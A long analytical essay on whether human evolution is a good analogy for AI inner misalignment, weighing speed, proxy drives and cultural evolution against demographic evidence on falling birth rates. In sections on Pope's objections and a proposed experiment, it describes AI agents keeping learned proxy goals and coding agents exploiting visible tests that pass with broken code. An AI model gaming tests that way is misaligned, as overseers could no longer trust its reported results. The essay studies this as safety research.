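Byrnes accepts that people can supervise AIs much more closely than Ev supervised humans, and says this "really changes the mental image". He has less confidence in tests before release, because he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet is still radically uncertain about what humanity will be like. He also expects developers to give AIs more freedom, because an AI that runs a company has to work out things that nobody anticipated.

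The story has a gap, because behaviour can surprise Ev without lowering fitness. A man who reads his horoscope, plays video games every evening and has five children would surprise her without disappointing her. Byrnes thinks it is pointless to ask whether she would be pleased overall, because she is fictional and we could give her many different goals. The story shows convincingly that fixed drives can produce unforeseen behaviour, but we would need data on actual descendants to find out whether that behaviour lowered fitness.

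### Whether fitness was ever a target

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the idea that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He thinks evolution selects particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it selects them.

He uses the example of a breeder who prefers light moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 carry one light and one dark copy, and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group reproduce, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the 120 light copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The light variant has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant 2,600/80 = 32.5. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the two fitness values measure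 how strongly, so it would be odd to describe her as optimizing for fitness. The calculation is the same when birds do the selecting.

Sotala concludes that we should compare modern humans with the traits selection actually favoured. People still care about their children, feel jealousy and enjoy stories. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them, so 78 percent either had children or wanted them. He also denies that contraception broke a simple link between sex and children. Infanticide and neglect have long allowed people to limit their families, so raising children always required a desire to keep them alive. In his view, humans have always weighed children against other things, and modern conditions have changed the balance. He takes this as, if anything, weak evidence that an AI would keep the values its training gave it.

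A published reply accepts many of these facts but denies that they exempt humans from the analogy. A breeder can pick a colour at random, whereas in nature the favoured colour depends on which moths survive. When soot darkens the trees, dark moths become more common because birds overlook them. Selection still favours survival and reproduction when the favoured colour changes, so they have a better claim to be the target. More importantly, the argument works without a single target, because it only requires that drives persist after their consequences have changed, and Sotala agrees that this happens. Infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception, because a pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy whether or not the child lives.

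The remaining dispute is over how far behaviour can change. The reply distinguishes drives that prescribe an action, such as breathing, from abstract ones that leave the action to reasoning. Curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible, and now it leads them to launch rockets. Fear of death and concern for others existed for millennia before they led people to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answers that people from the distant past would easily understand these motives, so there is little reason to expect a catastrophic break. But understandable motives can still reduce fitness, as when a couple prefer travelling to having children, a choice an ancestor could fully sympathise with.

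Sotala's rewording makes little difference to an artificial loop. Whether we say the loop selects for a high score or for whichever habits happened to raise the score, an agent may keep one of those habits after it stops helping, and the score will then fall.

### Retraining or deployment

Pope describes the forager and the office worker as separate training runs, which is also an objection to this view. If each modern human is trained anew, the human case is not an example of a trained system misbehaving after deployment.

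Pope is right about the brain of someone born today, but natural selection acts on what people inherit, which includes their reward circuitry and their capacity to learn. These took shape in ancestral conditions and now operate in modern ones with little change. The human case therefore resembles deployment if "the system" means the inherited parts, but Pope's description is better if it means an adult's learned behaviour.

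Some people also lived through the change themselves. A woman who was thirty when oral contraceptives reached her country had already learned most of what she knew about sex and family life under the old conditions, but she could still learn to use the pill within a day. She would have done so with the same brain, guided by drives she already had.

Agents that learn in context and keep memories resemble this woman more than they resemble either of Pope's training runs. Their weights stay fixed, as in deployment, but their behaviour keeps changing as they learn, as in training. Pope's distinction is a good reason not to use the human case to predict what a frozen model will do with unfamiliar input. But agents that keep learning still have the problem, because an unsuitable inner target can direct the new learning too. The distinction even gives some reason to think that such agents could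 change more than a frozen model would.

### A prediction that separates drives from speed

If drives explain the departure from fitness, changing what agents aim for should change how far they depart, even when the speed of learning relative to evolution stays fixed. Suppose an algorithm breeds coding agents and selects them by the share of hidden tests their programs pass. Every agent attempts 100 tasks per generation. Half the agents aim to pass the hidden tests, while the others aim to pass a set of visible tests. At first the two sets of tests agree closely, so both groups score equally well. Partway through a generation, the experimenter makes the visible tests easy to pass with code that doesn't work.

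If drives cause the hidden-test score to fall, it should fall mainly among agents that aim at the visible tests. If speed alone is the cause, the score should fall by a similar amount in both groups, because they learn equally fast. The experimenter could then reduce the agents that aim at the visible tests to 10 tasks per generation. They might take more generations to discover the shortcut, but if drives are the cause, they should still end up using it.

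Setting an agent's target is harder than writing its instructions, since an agent told to pass hidden tests may have learned to pursue something else. In *My objections*, Pope makes a related argument that if eating ice cream produced no reward, people would not become more inclined to seek it out, however quickly they learned. One objection is that this amounts to telling developers to use the correct reward function, which they don't know how to write. Pope grants that this isn't easy, because many modern methods use learned reward functions whose exact shape their creators don't know. A small artificial loop with a simple reward avoids most of that difficulty. We can't make the same comparison with human history, because populations differ greatly in how fast their cultures change but share nearly the same innate drives.

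## The view that culture is a second selection process with its own criterion

On the view that culture is a second selection process, ideas and practices evolve much as genes do. People copy them, sometimes with changes, and copy some more often than others. The ones people copy most become common, whether or not they help anyone have children. For example, a boy in a Tibetan village learns from others that he could spend his life unmarried in a monastery, which he would never have thought of by himself. The practice existed before he was born, and it will disappear unless people keep passing it on.

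### What spreads is what people copy

Dawkins (1976) gave this view its best-known form in *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that anything that makes copies of itself, with occasional errors and unequal success, will tend to evolve, and that genes are only the most familiar example. He coined the word *meme* for a unit of culture that passes between brains by imitation, such as a tune or a way of building arches. One of his examples is the song of the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. On one island the males had about nine songs between them, and each young male learned his song from neighbours instead of inheriting it from his father. New songs arose when a bird miscopied an old one, and other young males then learned the new version accurately.

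Memes compete for people's time and attention, because a brain can do only a few things at once. Dawkins concluded that a custom may have spread "simply because it is advantageous to itself". Some of his colleagues objected that an idea's psychological appeal depends on brains that natural selection built, so the explanation must end in genetic advantage. He agreed that such brains bring genetic advantages, but replied that once brains can imitate, a new kind of evolution begins that need not promote genetic advantage. This is a good reply, because selection may explain why people can learn songs even if not every song helps them have children.

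Dawkins offered no mathematical models, but Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman had already begun to build some. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* describes how they compared vertical transmission, from parents, with oblique transmission from randomly chosen members of the group, and calculated how each affected the average and variation of a trait. They developed this work into a book in 1981. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treated culture as a system of inheritance alongside genes. They argued that if people learn from teachers as well as parents, cultural selection can favour traits that help people become teachers at the expense of traits that help them become parents.

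In a 2023 reply to Pope, who sees culture mainly as a wider channel between generations, Jan Kulveit argued that culture is a second evolutionary search running on human brains. In his account, the search took off when ideas began to spread faster than they died out, as an epidemic does when each case causes more than one new case. It continues when individual brains die, and it found fire, symbolic language and the division of labour far faster than genes could have. Kulveit calls this search misaligned with genetic evolution, which had kept the brains of other species mostly in line with fitness.

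Culture in this sense is a third process, distinct from the outer and inner loops, that connects the inner loops of many people. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti therefore propose a "memetic objective" in addition to the objectives of genes and individuals.

### Why it matters whom people learn from

When children learn a practice only from their parents, its spread is limited by how many surviving children those parents have. This limit does not apply to practices that people learn from peers or teachers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Competition between Memes and Genes* adds that one person can have only a few children but can pass an idea to an almost unlimited number of people.

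A simple condition, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this matters. In a population of constant size, the average person leaves one surviving child, if we credit each child to only one parent. A rare practice cuts its carriers' surviving children by a share *s*. A share *b* of those children adopt it, and each carrier also wins *h* unrelated converts per generation. The practice spreads if

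(1 − *s*)*b* + *h* > 1.

Suppose the practice reduces the number of its carriers' surviving children by 30 percent (*s* = 0.3) and 90 percent of the remaining children adopt it (*b* = 0.9). Children then replace only 63 percent of carriers, so *h* must exceed 0.37, and three converts for every eight carriers are just enough. A practice that reduces the number of surviving children cannot spread if *h* is zero, even if every child adopts it. If *h* is greater than 1, the practice spreads even when its carriers have no children at all.

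Speed affects the outcome through *h*. Suppose one in twenty attempts to pass the practice to an outsider succeeds. If a carrier makes five attempts per generation, *h* is 0.25 and the practice dies out. With eight attempts, *h* is 0.4 and the practice spreads, and with more than twenty it spreads even among the childless. The relevant speed ratio is therefore the number of attempts to teach outsiders per generation. Extra teaching within the family has much less effect, because even if daily explanation raises *b* to 1, it cannot make up for the children the parents didn't have. The same is true of artificial agents, since notes inherited from a parent come from an agent that selection kept, while a message from a peer may come from one that is about to score badly.

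The condition determines whether a rare practice can start to spread, but not how common it will become, because *h* falls as carriers run out of people to convert. It also leaves out any benefit to the carriers' relatives. A practice can reduce births without reducing the number of surviving children. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a model by Fogarty and colleagues in which a trait that lowers fertility but improves survival can spread to everyone under some routes of transmission, and the population then grows.

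Researchers have measured how fast culture changes, but they haven't measured *h*. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, reports Charles Perreault's comparison of 573 archaeological cases with rates of change in fossils. Per generation, the dimensions of pots, points and houses changed about 50 times faster than those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones. Pope assumed a much larger factor, 100,000, and neither figure measures change in family size.

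### Whether genes hold culture on a leash

Lumsden and Wilson (1982), in *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture*, reject the idea that culture can evolve independently of genes. They argue that genes shape the brain and hormones so that people find some ideas easier to learn or more attractive than others, tendencies they call epigenetic rules. Natural selection favours people whose rules lead them to useful choices, so harmful practices should eventually lose their appeal. Wilson had written in 1978 that "the genes hold culture on a leash" (quoted in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*). He thought the leash was very long, but that values would inevitably be constrained by their effects on the gene pool.

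The book that the précis summarises makes a stronger claim. According to Tyler (2012), in *Lumsden and Wilson, Genes, Mind and Culture*, Lumsden and Wilson believed they could show that harmful culture cannot persist for long. Tyler thinks they were wrong to treat genes and culture as a single cycle, and that culture is better understood as a partly independent evolutionary process.

The strength of the leash depends on how quickly genes can respond to a harmful practice. Genes could reduce *h* in the condition above by making people harder to convert. Suppose 1 percent of a population inherits a resistance to the practice and has 5 percent more surviving children as a result. On the simplest assumptions about inheritance, the resistance would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to reach half the population. The gene variant that lets northern Europeans digest milk as adults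 shows one of the strongest signs of recent selection in the human genome, yet Boyd and colleagues note that it took about 5,000 years to become moderately common. There may well be a leash, but a practice that people learn from strangers could do a lot of harm before genes responded.

The milk example also shows culture changing genes, since the variant became useful only once people kept dairy animals. *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010) examines the hypothesis that culture has played a leading role in genetic evolution, and *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021) concludes that culture is probably driving human evolution. This is evidence against a short leash but not of fitness divergence, since dairy farming presumably helped farmers raise more children.

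### Religious celibacy

Lifelong celibacy looks like the clearest case of a practice that spreads despite its effect on fitness. Dawkins points out that a gene for celibacy would almost always die out, but the practice could spread if unmarried priests had more time to influence young people. For that to happen, each celibate priest would need to win more than one celibate convert per generation. Dawkins offers this only "for the sake of argument" and doesn't show that celibacy makes priests more persuasive.

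Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, argue that celibacy can increase fitness after all. They surveyed 530 Tibetan households in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son, usually not the eldest, to a monastery. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men without one, perhaps because they had less competition for the family's wealth. In their mathematical model, parents gain fitness whenever a son's celibacy gives his brothers more extra children than he forgoes, because parents are equally related to all their sons. The monk himself gains under much narrower conditions, so the model predicts a substantial minority of monks only if parents make the decision.

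von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, object that 1.75 is less than 2. Two lay sons with average families would give their parents more grandchildren than one monk and one lay son with 1.75 times the average. Few families in this population could have had enough sons to come out ahead, because the government had limited them to three children.

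*Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023) replies that younger sons have fewer children anyway. Among men who had a brother and were not monks, firstborns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45, a total of 1.53. Parents therefore lose no grandchildren by making the younger son a monk if the elder then has at least 1.42 times as many children as he otherwise would. In a new analysis of firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had an estimated 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not. This is above the threshold, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.12 to 2.27, so a loss remains possible. The survey took place in 2017 and included men born as late as 2000, so many younger brothers may not have finished having children. If so, the comparison understates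 how many grandchildren the family gives up.

The number of grandchildren is more direct evidence. Among men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had an estimated 1.14 times as many grandchildren, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.51. Micheletti and colleagues say their model predicts no difference once the practice has reached equilibrium. That may be true, but then these data cannot distinguish a beneficial practice from a neutral or mildly harmful one.

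*Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) provides broader evidence for the family explanation. It compares 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was more common in monogamous societies and probably also where families could pass on land. Monks were more likely where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family paid, although the evidence for nuns was weak. Celibates' success as recruiters would not, on its own, obviously explain this link with marriage payments. But the comparison doesn't measure how many descendants anyone had, and religion also made a large difference. Buddhist and Christian societies were especially likely to have celibate institutions, while many African societies had none, even where Christianity had a long history.

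Both explanations may be partly right, because two practices are involved. One is the monk's celibacy, which lasts only if monasteries keep finding recruits. The other is his parents' practice of sending a son to the monastery, which their other sons can learn from them. If those sons have enough extra children to make up for the monk having none, the parents' practice can last with few converts from outside the family, though it still needs religious teachers to make the option available. Celibacy is therefore a weaker example of culture overriding fitness than it seems, and adults who join against their family's interests would be a better one.

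### Whether learners copy or reconstruct

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people seldom copy ideas in the way that cells copy genes. A child who hears a folk tale remembers the gist, and when she retells it she fills the gaps with whatever seems natural to her. If most people fill the gaps in similar ways, their versions will converge on a few stable forms, which Sperber calls attractors. The tale can then survive without accurate copying, and selection among copies explains much less.

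Dawkins saw part of this problem and admitted to being "on shaky ground" about the accuracy of copying, since scientists alter almost every idea they pass on. He answered that a meme consists only of the essential content shared by everyone who understands an idea. This answer is too easy, because it makes copying accurate by definition. In a note to the 1989 edition, he wrote that he was not sure whether human culture has what a Darwinian process requires.

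Boyd and colleagues have a better answer, based on technology. Tools closely fit local conditions, whereas they should look much the same everywhere if shared habits of mind determined what people make. People also cannot easily reconstruct such tools on their own. Sir John Franklin's expedition spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy in a region where the Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The explorers had the same mental abilities as the Inuit but lacked what the Inuit had learned from one another. This is strong evidence that people pass on some skills fairly accurately, but weaker evidence about religious beliefs or manners, where errors are less likely to be fatal and a learner's sense of what is plausible may matter more.

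However, a practice that lowers fitness can spread even when people copy it only loosely. If one woman enters a convent out of devotion and inspires another who wants to avoid an arranged marriage to do the same, the practice has spread, even though their reasons differ. Attractors don't necessarily favor fitness either, because a habit of mind can make an idea that lowers fitness seem natural.

### Copying the successful

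People also choose whom to copy, and they often choose someone who is doing well. Micheletti and colleagues argue that socially learned customs can still serve fitness, because people adopt or reject them according to their payoffs. People can also drop an idea after seeing the trouble it caused someone else, so culture can correct some mistakes faster than natural selection, which acts only through births and deaths.

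This keeps culture tied to fitness only if the payoffs people notice correlate with fitness. Micheletti and colleagues support their claim with experiments on public-goods games, in which the payoff is money. In everyday life a learner can see a neighbour's herd or reputation, but not how many great-grandchildren the neighbour will have. The urge to copy prestigious people is thus a proxy drive. It would have served fitness well where the most admired people also raised the most children, but it can fail to serve fitness where they don't.

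Copying admired people can misfire even when their success is real, because learners rarely know which habits produced it and may copy all of them. Suppose a respected scholar marries late and raises one child where his neighbours raise two, so that *s* is 0.5. If *b* is again 0.9, late marriage spreads as long as each such scholar wins more than 0.55 converts on average. One pupil per scholar who copies the late marriage along with the study habits is enough. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* adds that chance matters more when many people copy a few, because a trait may come from only a few individuals.

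The same work describes a proposal by Newson and colleagues that people encourage their kin to have children slightly more than they encourage others. In communities where most social contact is with kin, this small bias and natural selection together can keep large families normal. Migration, schooling and work outside the family bring more contact with unrelated people, so the encouragement weakens, which may be one reason family size has fallen. If this is right, a change in whom people learned from could have been enough to move their behaviour away from fitness, without any increase in how fast they learned.

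## Whether humans have departed from fitness, and whether the timing fits

Explanations based on speed, drives and culture all assume that humans have departed from fitness. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that they have not. He measures a species' evolutionary success by the number of copies of its genes, and estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. Over 8 billion people are alive today, compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

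Cannell also describes a real failure, in which intelligence tends to make animals stop reproducing. In that case, archaeologists might find the ruins of earlier species that built cities and then died out, but they have found none. This is weak evidence, because humans are the only species known to have built cities, so we have no other cases to compare.

He doesn't think it matters that many individuals leave no children, because that is normal in most species and natural selection works through many variants, most of which die out. In his view, a brain can pursue a rough substitute for fitness and still count as a success, as long as billions of such brains make human genes more common.

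### A species' numbers and an individual's choices

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a dialogue between Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. The critic objects that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whatever happens to the total population. TekhneMakre had illustrated this in a comment on Cannell's essay with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than others of their species, but every copy of A slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A will spread to the whole species even if it drives the species extinct, while gene B will disappear even though it would have made the species more numerous.

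Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, and that selection among them holds genes like A in check. TekhneMakre answers that the vast majority of the selection that shaped humans happened within the species. This seems right for human drives. It also means that total population is the wrong measure, because it counts the growth that farming and medicine brought to humanity as a success even for people who had no children.

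TekhneMakre suggests asking instead whether people could have had more children if they had tried. Many obviously could have, since couples who could afford to raise children use contraception. On this view, the size of the human population is largely a side effect of technology that people invented for other reasons. Cannell points to exceptions, including men who committed crimes to father more children through sperm donation, but such men are rare.

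This test confirms that people don't aim at fitness. But fitness divergence requires an actual loss, not just falling short of a maximum that no animal reaches. The loss must also be relative to other people. If every couple had half as many children, nobody's share of the next generation would change. To find a loss, we have to compare people who limit their families with people who don't, and follow their descendants.

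### Birth rates today

Average birth rates show how far behaviour has moved, though they can't settle whether humans have departed from fitness. According to UN figures in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), women had an average of 4.9 children in the 1950s and about 2.3 in 2023. A population is usually estimated to need 2.1 births per woman to replace itself without migration. Only four countries were below that rate in 1950, compared with 136 countries and territories in the UN's 2026 estimates. The rate was 0.76 in South Korea and about seven in Chad. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) cites a slightly earlier UN count of 131 countries, with about 68 percent of the world's people.

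World fertility is now close to replacement level. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. The UN had projected 2.23 births per woman for 2026, but after adjusting for recent birth registrations, they estimate 2.19 at most. They calculate that replacement currently requires about 2.20, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that a gap of 0.01 is within measurement error.

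Another problem with Cannell's measure, population size, is that it can keep rising for decades after births fall below replacement, because large generations born earlier are still having children and older people are living longer. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world population to keep growing until around 2056, when it would peak at about 9 billion, and the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

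On the other hand, the fall in births exaggerates the fall in surviving children. If a third of children die before adulthood, five births leave about 3.3 adults, while if almost all survive, 2.2 births leave nearly 2.2. Pope's "near-total misalignment" is also hard to reconcile with the average woman having about two children, since people with no evolved interest in children would have little reason to raise any.

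### Whether small families pay off later

People who have fewer children may give each a better start and so end up with more descendants. But a couple with two children will have as many grandchildren as a couple with four only if the two average twice as many children each as the four.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace these people's biological descendants to the end of 2009. The study compared people from families of different sizes and social positions, then did the same for those people's children and grandchildren.

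Small families helped descendants prosper. People from families with one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university. People from small families benefited most when their parents already had a high social position, and much of the advantage persisted, in weaker form, among their children and grandchildren.

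But Goodman and colleagues found no corresponding gain in reproduction, which they measured by survival to age 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. They also estimated each person's long-term fitness as

*F* = Σ *r*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is descendant *i*'s genetic relatedness to that person, from one half for a child to one sixteenth for a great-great-grandchild, and *v*ᵢ is the number of further children that descendant could expect to have. The number of children a person had strongly predicted *F*. In the summary that accompanied the paper, Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), the conclusion is that small families end up with fewer descendants in the long run.

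This is strong evidence against the view that small families are a successful long-term strategy, but it comes from one country with a welfare state and no war or famine during the period. Inherited wealth might matter more to survival in a disaster that happens once in several centuries, and four generations are too few to rule that out. Defenders of the strategy who rely on this possibility would have to show that such disasters are common and selective enough to make up for a loss in every ordinary generation.

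Having a small family may have done more for fitness in the past than it does now. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence of a trade-off between the number and the success of offspring among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. A mother who had more children did not necessarily have proportionately more grandchildren. In modern Sweden almost every child survives, so much of the benefit of having fewer children has gone.

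Goodman and colleagues describe the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation of why restraint continued anyway. People evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to weigh children against them, because wealth and status used to bring more surviving offspring. Modern labour markets give people much more to strive for, while even poor parents can usually keep their children alive. The Swedish results fit this account well. The proxy drive still led to richer and better educated descendants, but without the reproductive benefit that used to come with wealth and status.

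The kin explanation, that people have fewer children when they spend less time among relatives who encourage them to have children, has less direct support. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* (2026) finds that people whose maternal grandmother was alive when they were 15 went on to have more children. But its results for siblings may reflect competition for inheritance or marriage partners, which suggests that living among kin does not always raise fertility. The study recorded which relatives were alive, but not what they said or how often they met, so it cannot show whether encouragement made the difference.

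### How fast culture changes

Researchers' estimates of how much faster culture changes than genes differ enormously, and the main reason is that they measure different things.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found the 50-fold difference per generation between artefacts, such as arrowheads and pots, and animal bodies. He expressed rates of change in darwins, a unit of proportional change:

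rate = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/Δ*t*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average size at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years.

Both cultural and biological change look slower when measured over longer intervals. The average beak in a finch population may grow in a dry year and shrink in a wet one, so two measurements a thousand years apart miss most of the movement. Perreault therefore compared culture and biology over equal intervals. Over one year, the typical rates were 21,989 darwins for artefacts and 14,707 for animals, or changes of about 2.2 and 1.5 percent. Over 1,000 years, they were 348.5 and 60.85 darwins, or about 42 and 6 percent. Culture changed faster, but only by a factor of 1.5 over one year and just under six over 1,000 years.

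Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes a 2020 study by Lambert, Leroi and colleagues. They tracked features of 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 medical articles, and compared them with well-studied moths, snails and finches. The cultural traits changed at about the same rate as the animals. Loud guitars, for instance, went in and out of fashion but remained common in hit songs for decades.

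In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that these animals have generations of about a year. He thinks the relevant comparison is with an animal that lives as long as a human. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of his cultural traits changes faster than human biology, but defends the comparison because a song can influence other songs within a year. He also expects that computers, which his team could not include, would have changed much faster. They disagree mostly about the unit of time, since moths go through about twenty generations in one human generation.

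Perreault's *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026) compares how quickly humans and other mammals spread across land. According to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026), he used the ranges of nearly 6,000 mammal species to work out how the area a lineage covers depends on its age, number of species and variety of body sizes. He then estimated that a typical mammal lineage would need 88 million years to cover as much land as humans do. It would also need about 2,200 species, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Humans took about 300,000 years, which is roughly 300 times faster.

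That figure is less secure than the measurements of pots and beaks, because no other mammal species covers nearly as much land. The closest, the grey wolf, has half the human range. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi, who was not involved, points out in the same article that cooperation, language or individual intelligence may account for part of the difference.

| Estimate | What it compares | Culture relative to genes |
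|---|---|---|
| Pope | Information that lasts, from assumed values | About 100,000 times faster |
| Perreault (2012), over one year | Sizes of artefacts and animal bodies | 1.5 times faster |
| Perreault (2012), over 1,000 years | The same | 5.7 times faster |
| Perreault (2012), per generation | The same, without fossils | About 50 times faster |
| Lambert and colleagues | Songs, cars, novels and medical articles against fast-evolving animals | About equal |
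| Perreault (2026) | Time needed to spread over the human range | About 300 times faster |

The low figures don't refute Pope's, because an arrowhead can't keep growing the way a stock of knowledge can. Replacing bows with guns greatly changes a society's knowledge, but it doesn't show up as a change in arrowhead length. The 300-fold figure doesn't confirm his estimate either, even roughly, because it is about how far people spread, which depends on whether their knowledge was useful as well as how much of it they had.

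### Two hundred years out of seventy thousand

If culture's speed alone made people depart from fitness, the departure should have begun soon after culture overtook genes. The archaeological record suggests that culture overtook genes long ago. Fire use becomes much more visible from about 400,000 years ago across large parts of Africa, Asia and Europe, and MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021), in *Middle Pleistocene fire use*, see this as an early sign of ideas spreading widely between groups. The evolutionary biologist Andrea Manica told The New York Times (2025) that by about 70,000 years ago, people in different places were learning different skills to survive there.

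For most of this time, cumulative culture, in which people build on what others have worked out, seems to have increased the number of descendants people left. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a feedback in which larger populations can maintain more skills, and better skills can support larger populations. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* presents the growth of the human population from about 1 billion in the nineteenth century to over 8 billion today as a striking success of cultural and technological change.

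Sustained fertility decline, by contrast, is only about two centuries old. At 25 years per generation, 2,800 generations have passed in the last 70,000 years, and births have been falling in some part of the world for about the last eight. Earlier, local departures may have happened without leaving a trace, since nobody recorded family sizes for most of that time. But a group that lost fitness steadily for thousands of years would have died out, and humans instead spread across the planet.

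The timing therefore counts against speed alone as the explanation. A large gap in speed existed for at least tens of thousands of years and mostly helped people survive and reproduce. Perreault's 300-fold figure measures how much it helped. Fast learning cannot be enough to cause a departure from fitness, although it may be necessary.

Defenders of the speed explanation can reply that culture has accelerated, and that the gap became harmful only when it passed some threshold. Modern technology makes this plausible, but measured rates of change may exaggerate the acceleration. Archaeologists can date recent changes more finely than ancient ones, and change looks faster when measured over shorter intervals. In Perreault's data, the typical rate measured over one year is about 63 times the rate measured over 1,000 years, with no difference in the culture itself. He thinks this could explain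 much of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. Defenders would also need to specify the threshold before looking at birth rates, because otherwise they could choose one to fit any date.

Contraception is a better candidate for what changed, because it directly separates the drive for sex from its usual result, reproduction. But births began to fall in some countries long before the contraceptive pill, and Cannell says that forerunners of the condom are at least 5,000 years old. The recent change was that methods became reliable and large numbers of people wanted to use them. This happened too fast for selection to respond, and people welcomed it because of the drives they had.

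The most persuasive reply is that learning moved outside the family as mass schooling, cities and paid work expanded over roughly the same two centuries. This fits the dates and explains how fast cultural change could help fitness in one period and harm it in another. But it implies that the main cause is the source of learning, and that the speed of learning amplifies the effect.

A further test is whether birth rates are lowest where culture changes fastest. Qazinform gives 2025 rates of 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico, all below the 1.6 that La Nouvelle Tribune reports for the United States in 2024. If cultural speed means how quickly a country produces new technology, these figures count against the prediction. If it means how quickly people adopt new ways of life, Thailand and Colombia may be changing faster than the United States, and the prediction could be right.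 To test the prediction, we would need a measure of cultural change that doesn't depend on birth rates.

It also isn't clear that any single change is responsible for falling birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and find none of them sufficient alone. They speculate that modern societies have made large families expensive and childlessness easy. Governments that have tried lowering the cost of raising children haven't yet reversed the trend. South Korea spent about 270 billion dollars over 16 years on support for parents, and its birth rate continued to fall.

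### Whether genes will catch up

Human genes kept changing after culture became dominant, as the spread of adult milk digestion shows. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* gives changes in digestion as one example of genes and culture speeding each other up. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* dates many human gene variants to between about 300,000 and 2,000 years ago, well within the period of rapid cultural change. These dates rule out a genome fixed in the ancient past, but they don't show that culture caused the variants to spread.

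Adult milk digestion took about 5,000 years, or 200 generations, to become moderately common, but a genetic response to low birth rates could come much sooner. Milk digestion depended on particular variants that were rare at first, whereas differences in how many children people want or have can draw on many variants that are already common. Selection also acts on family size itself.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, report that the heritability of family size was close to zero before modern fertility decline, but that most estimates for modern populations lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Among Danish women, it reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. The reason may be that an inherited fondness for children has little effect where almost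 everyone has a large family, but a considerable effect once people can choose.

Their model changes the birth rate *f* in each five-year step by

Δ*f* = (*h*²/*g*)(*θ* − *f*).

Here *h*² is heritability, *g* is the number of five-year steps in a generation, and *θ* is the average number of children in the family of a randomly chosen child. This average is higher than *f* because large families contain more children. If three women have zero, two and four children, the average per woman is two, but the six children come from families with an average of 3.3 children.

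Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of independent events. For that distribution, *θ* is always *f* + 1, so the final bracket equals 1. With a heritability of 0.3 and six steps per generation, the birth rate rises by 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 over a 30-year generation. Their median forecast for 2095–2100 is 2.21 births per woman worldwide, compared with 1.82 without heritability. For Europe, the figures are 2.46 and 1.83.

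That is very fast by the standards of natural selection, but culture has changed fertility faster. World fertility has fallen by nearly 0.04 children per woman a year since the 1950s, about four times as fast as selection would raise it in this model. In the average country studied by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, it has fallen by 0.062 a year, about six times as fast. These ratios are more relevant to fitness than any in the table because both rates concern the number of children people have. But the cultural decline in fertility must eventually stop, since fertility can't fall below zero, while selection can continue as long as heritable differences remain.

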